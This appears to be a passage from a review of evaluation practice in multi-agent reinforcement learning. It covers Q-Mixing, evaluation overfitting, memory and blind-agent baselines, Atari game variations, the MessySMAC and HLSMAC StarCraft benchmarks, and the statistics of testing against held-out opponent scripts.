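Smith and colleagues tested Q-Mixing in a small football game with five fixed opponents. Across hundreds of different mixtures of these opponents, it did slightly better than an agent trained directly against an equal mixture with the same total amount of practice, though its results varied more. In a second game, where two players gather apples from a shared orchard, Q-Mixing also did better than an agent trained on a mixture of three opponents. Specialisation may explain this. An agent that practised against only one of the three collected about 228 points against it, compared with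 about 208 for the agent trained on the mixture, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The simplest version keeps the probabilities ψ_k fixed throughout the game. Smith and colleagues also trained a classifier to update them from what the agent currently sees. This improved results on average in the orchard game but made them more variable, because an agent that misidentifies its opponent may choose badly for the whole game.

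The memory and computation needed for the Q-values grow in proportion to the number of opponents. Smith and colleagues reduced both by training one small network to imitate the combined policy, and that network performed about as well, with slightly more variation. Q-Mixing can also be combined with policy-space response oracles, the approach that Bighashdel and colleagues worked to make more efficient. Each round of that approach trains a reply to a mixture of the existing policies, adds it to the pool and calculates a new mixture. Q-Mixing can construct a reply to the new mixture from values that the agent has already learned, and Smith and colleagues report that the combination greatly reduces the total training time.

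Q-Mixing prepares an agent for new mixtures of familiar opponents. If an opponent behaves unlike any of them, the classifier can only represent it as a mixture of the familiar ones, and the agent will choose its action based on that mixture.

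## What a game benchmark should randomise and what it should hold back

A win rate measures performance on the particular maps, opponent and starting positions used in the games. Readers of a leaderboard usually want to know more than that, such as whether an algorithm learns to cooperate or whether a policy could beat an army it has never met. A benchmark can support these wider claims only if it varies or holds back some of its conditions, and doing so has drawbacks.

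### Reasons to keep the game fixed

If everyone plays the same game, researchers can compare new scores with old ones. SMACv2 lost this comparability when it replaced SMAC's battles with randomised ones. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) introduced MessySMAC, a noisier version of SMAC that keeps the original maps so that researchers can still compare results on them.

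Fixed games also take fewer runs to evaluate. In a fully deterministic game, a deterministic policy gets the same score every time, so one game is enough. When results vary, distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 65% one takes about 750 games with each policy for the difference to be twice its standard error.

A fixed game also makes the task clear. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) starts from the target distribution, the range of conditions an algorithm is intended for. Tailoring an algorithm to that range counts as fitting, even if the algorithm then fails everywhere else. Overfitting means tailoring it to the test at the expense of the target. By these definitions, a team that hides until SMAC's default enemy gets stuck has fitted its task if that enemy really is the target.

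### When the designer overfits

Whiteson and colleagues accept that results from a single game can be meaningful if the designers don't build in what they know about it. This is hard to guarantee, because a designer picks the learning rate, network and input format after seeing how each choice performs, and a simulator allows unlimited attempts. The algorithm itself can then overfit to the game, even if it trains each policy from scratch.

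They call the general problem evaluation overfitting, which means that an algorithm does well in the test but not in the target distribution. Their extreme example is an "algorithm" that contains the well-known solution to Mountain Car, a standard problem, and never learns anything. It would beat every algorithm that had to learn the solution.

Their remedy is to test on many environments sampled from a distribution. To demonstrate it, they compared three kinds of agent that divide each observed quantity, such as speed, into intervals. The first adjusted its intervals to the values it met, the second used a single range wide enough for every environment, and the third received the correct range for each environment. For each of three problems, the researchers tried 3,024 settings of each kind of agent on 25 variations, then tested the best on 100 new variations.

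The adaptive agents beat those with the wide range on all three and roughly matched those given the right range. Adapting would have brought no benefit in a single environment, because the designer could have found the right range by trial and error. Whiteson and colleagues admit that they designed the variations to favour the adaptive agents. The experiment shows that a fixed test cannot detect some abilities, but it provides little evidence of how often that matters.

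### Matching the test to the fault

Designers of a game benchmark need to decide which fault they suspect before choosing what to vary, because each kind of variation catches some faults and misses others. CoinRun, for example, randomised its level layouts but always put the coin at the end of the level.

| Suspected fault | Test | What passing does not show |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised sequence can win the game | Train a policy that sees only the clock, and check that it loses | That no fixed plan could win, or that ordinary policies watch the right things |
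| The policy has learned one opponent's habits | Play it against held-out scripts | That it can handle behaviour unlike any of those scripts |
| The policy follows a shortcut | Edit the game so that the cue no longer predicts the right action, as HackAtari does | That it ignores cues nobody thought to edit |
| The policy has memorised layouts | Play it on held-out levels | That it can handle characters that behave differently |
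| The game doesn't require memory | Train matched policies with and without memory, and check that memory helps | That policies use their memory to work out whom they are facing |
| The designers have tuned to the test | Have someone else test on conditions the designers haven't seen | That those conditions resemble the intended use |

The clock-only and memory tests evaluate the game, and the middle three evaluate a particular policy. If a clock-only policy wins, researchers can find out what an ordinary policy has learned only by disturbing its games, for instance with sticky actions or new starting positions.

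### Policies that see nothing at all

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, used an even stricter baseline than the clock, with blind agents that received no observations. In the test game, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' choices, and they share a reward for correct predictions. Ordinary agents see their two neighbours' previous actions.

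When four agents learned together, those with sight and memory scored 9.97 and blind agents without memory scored 9.23. The agents had settled on a convention, so each could predict its partners without watching them. When the researchers replaced two of the four with scripted partners, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every kind of agent. Sight and memory barely helped (4.80, compared with 4.62 for the blind agents without memory), because training had never rewarded the agents for using them.

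Next, new agents trained with two scripted partners from the start. Each partner repeated a fixed cycle of actions but began every game at a random point in it, like the guard at the crossing. Agents with memory now learned to predict their partners, those without memory did worse, and the blind ones failed. Because the learning algorithm had not changed, Tessera and colleagues attribute agents' empty conventions to the design of the game. This experiment supports them, at least for a game as simple as theirs.

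### Does the game need memory?

If policies without memory do just as well on a benchmark, the scores can't show whether agents use past behaviour to identify an opponent.

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of policies on 37 scenarios from popular cooperative benchmarks, including SMAX and the card game Hanabi. The policies in each pair differed only in whether they had memory. Memory reliably raised the score in only 43% of the scenarios.

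They also measured whether policies used their memory, with the ratio

I(H; A | O) / H(A | O).

The denominator is the uncertainty about an agent's action A once its current observation O is known. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty disappears when the agent's history H is also known. Suppose an agent facing the same screen goes left half the time and right half the time. The ratio is 1 if its history determines which way it goes, and 0 if it chooses at random.

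Every learned policy showed some dependence on history, even in games where memory didn't raise the score. Judging by this ratio alone, a researcher would conclude that all 37 scenarios exercise memory. Comparing scores can also mislead, because a significance test can miss a small benefit and a network with memory may be harder to train. It is therefore safer to conclude that memory didn't help these algorithms than that it can't help in these games.

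### Atari's built-in variations

Some games already include conditions that a benchmark can hold back. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, proposed testing agents on the alternative modes and difficulty levels of Atari games. The games' designers made these decades earlier to entertain people, so no researcher could have chosen them to favour an algorithm.

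Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default version of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on nine variations. They also trained DQN directly on each variation, and trained other agents on the default version with L2 regularisation and dropout. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely on a few of them.

| Variation | Trained on default | Trained on default, regularised | Trained on the variation |
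|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, faster and heavier traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, the same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Hero, starts at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| Hero, starts at a later level | 34 | 30 | 326 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 |
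| Space Invaders, moving shields and a wider ship | 140 | 146 | 699 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 290 | 518 |

The Freeway score of 0.1 can't be attributed to the default training alone, because the last column shows that DQN scored zero on that variation even when it trained on it. Without that column, the score would look like the worst case of overfitting in the table. The Hero results are also ambiguous, because the default agents got no further than level 3 or 4 and the test began beyond anything they had seen.

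Testing the Freeway agents throughout training gives better evidence. On the two variations with heavier traffic, scores rose at first and then fell as the agents kept training on the default game. The variations didn't get harder during training, so difficulty can't explain the fall. Regularisation removed most of this decline but didn't close the gaps elsewhere, and in Breakout it made the result worse.

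DQN's baseline scores came from games with sticky actions, so such noise evidently doesn't prepare a network for a change in the traffic. The result is old, but newer algorithms failed in similar ways in the HackAtari experiments of 2025.

This approach is limited mainly by how few versions exist. The 48 games with more than one version have 414 between them, an average of fewer than nine each, and all of them are public.

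### MessySMAC: noisy sight and random openings

MessySMAC changes the StarCraft battles by making the agents take random steps before the game officially begins and by sometimes reversing the signs of the measurements in an agent's observation. In the main experiments, Phan and colleagues used 10 random steps and a 15% chance of reversal.

Only the random steps can make a memorised sequence fail. Memory helps an agent handle the reversals, because if it checks the same unchanging fact three times, each with an independent 15% chance of error, the majority answer is wrong only about 6% of the time.

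The changes altered which algorithms performed well. On the original map 2c_vs_64zg, MAPPO won 90% of games and QMIX 59%, and MAPPO also won most of its games on four of the other five maps. In MessySMAC, MAPPO made notable progress only on 2c_vs_64zg. AERIAL, the team's own algorithm, did best on all six maps. It trains on the agents' memories instead of the true state of the game, which the agents can't see during play.

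This is useful evidence that success on SMAC doesn't carry over to noisier battles. But one team designed both the benchmark and the winning algorithm, so the comparison isn't independent in the way that tests on the old Atari modes are. The enemy can also ambush the agents during the random opening, which makes the battle harder as well as less predictable. As in SMACv2, the enemy follows the built-in script.

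### HLSMAC: opponents with a trigger

*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and used more elaborate scripts, with 12 StarCraft scenarios based on stratagems from a Chinese classic. In one, 14 enemy units attack the agents' base while the agents' seven soldiers are too far away to defend it. If the soldiers approach the enemy's base, a trigger makes all 14 units turn back. The faster ones arrive first, so the soldiers can defeat them one group at a time.

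The conference version of *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an algorithm called RIIT won 93% of its games in one scenario (88% on average over three training runs), and replays showed that it wasn't using the intended stratagem. The designers had expected most methods to "fail inevitably unless they follow the stratagem", which turned out to be too strong. The later paper says only that most methods should "struggle".

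Hong and colleagues also measured how agents win, for example by how often units approach an important target or use special abilities. In one scenario, a human expert used abilities twice per game, while the learning algorithms' figures ranged from 0 to 600. The researchers also report that these measures often correlate strongly with win rates. That counts little in their favour here, because a measure that only tracks winning can't distinguish the intended stratagem from another way to win.

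Changing the trigger would be more informative. If the 14 attackers no longer turned back, a policy that relied on their retreat should lose far more often. If only half turned back, the game would test whether a policy had learned the general idea or one exact reaction. Currently, the best algorithm wins 97% of games in this scenario against an enemy that changes its plan during a game but always by the same rule.

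### Five opponents and a thousand games

Held-out scripts test for that kind of dependence, but a benchmark needs enough of them. Suppose a policy plays 200 games against each of five held-out scripts and wins 90%, 85%, 20%, 80% and 15%. (These numbers are invented.) The average is 58%. If we treat the 1,000 games as one pool, the standard error is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points, which looks precise.

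That figure describes how much the average might change if the policy replayed the same five opponents. A claim about opponents in general has to treat the scripts as the sample. The five win rates have a standard deviation of about 37 points, so the standard error is

37 / √5 ≈ 17 points.

The usual 95% interval for such a small sample runs from 12% to 104%, so the test gives almost no information about the average over other scripts. Playing a million games would shrink the 1.6 points to 0.05 but leave the 17 almost unchanged, because reducing the 17 requires more opponents.

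If other scripts vary as much as these five, dividing the same 1,000 games among 55 scripts would greatly reduce the standard error, to about 5 points. This assumes that researchers draw the scripts at random from the population of interest. If they pick the scripts by hand, they can't calculate how well those scripts represent the rest.

A small fixed set of opponents can rank algorithms reasonably well even when it is useless for predicting how often any of them would win against other opponents. Suppose a second policy's win rate is exactly five points lower than the first's against each of five scripts. Both average win rates have a standard error of 17 points, but the difference is the same every time, so the five scripts are fairly good evidence about which policy is better.

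### What an average can hide

A policy that wins 95% of its games against each of four scripts and none against a fifth has the same average win rate, 76%, as a policy that wins 76% against each of the five. If opponents in actual use can choose how to play, they will play like the fifth script, and the first policy will lose every game.

Counting head-to-head results would make this worse, since the first policy beats the second on four scripts out of five. Whiteson and colleagues recommend such counts when environments score on different scales, because an average then depends mostly on whichever environment has the largest scores. In their mixture of three problems, the adaptive agent with the best average did significantly worse than another in pairwise comparisons. Win rates already share a scale, so that reason doesn't apply to them.

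A benchmark should publish the result for every script, including the lowest. The lowest result may mean that the script is unbeatable or nearly so, which researchers can check by training a policy directly against it. It may also be bad luck. With 18 games against each of 55 scripts, a policy that has an even chance of winning every game would still, on average, win five or fewer against two or three of the scripts. Researchers can play more games against the scripts with the worst results before they call any of those results a failure.

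### After the held-out scripts become public

Once a benchmark publishes its held-out scripts, teams can overfit to them even if they obey the rule against training on them. A team might test 20 versions of its algorithm on the scripts and report only the best score. If the versions are equally good in general, but their scores on these particular scripts vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the reported score will be about 9 points too high on average.

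One of the defences Whiteson and colleagues describe is an open test, in which the designers know the distribution but the evaluator draws fresh environments from it each time. Designers then can't tune to particular draws, provided there are too many possibilities to cover. The 189 enemy configurations for SMAX in Kim and colleagues' study are few enough that an agent could train on all of them. Designers can also tailor an algorithm to the distribution itself, which is a problem if the distribution only approximates the conditions they care about.

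In a secret test, algorithm designers see some example environments but not the distribution they are drawn from. This protects better against overfitting, but someone independent has to run the test and keep the distribution secret. Whiteson and colleagues think this works for competitions but probably not for comparisons over many years. A third option also varies the distribution, so that an algorithm can't specialise in any one distribution, though this may take too many trials to be practical.

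A benchmark for scripted games could reasonably randomise starting positions, layouts and familiar scripts in public, and hold back whole kinds of behaviour, such as enemies that retreat or set ambushes. If it held back only new combinations of public settings, teams could still prepare for each setting. After each round, the organisers could publish the hidden scripts and write new ones. To keep scores comparable, they could save the old policies and run them against the new scripts too. Recent entries would still have some advantage, because their designers would have had more published scripts to train on.
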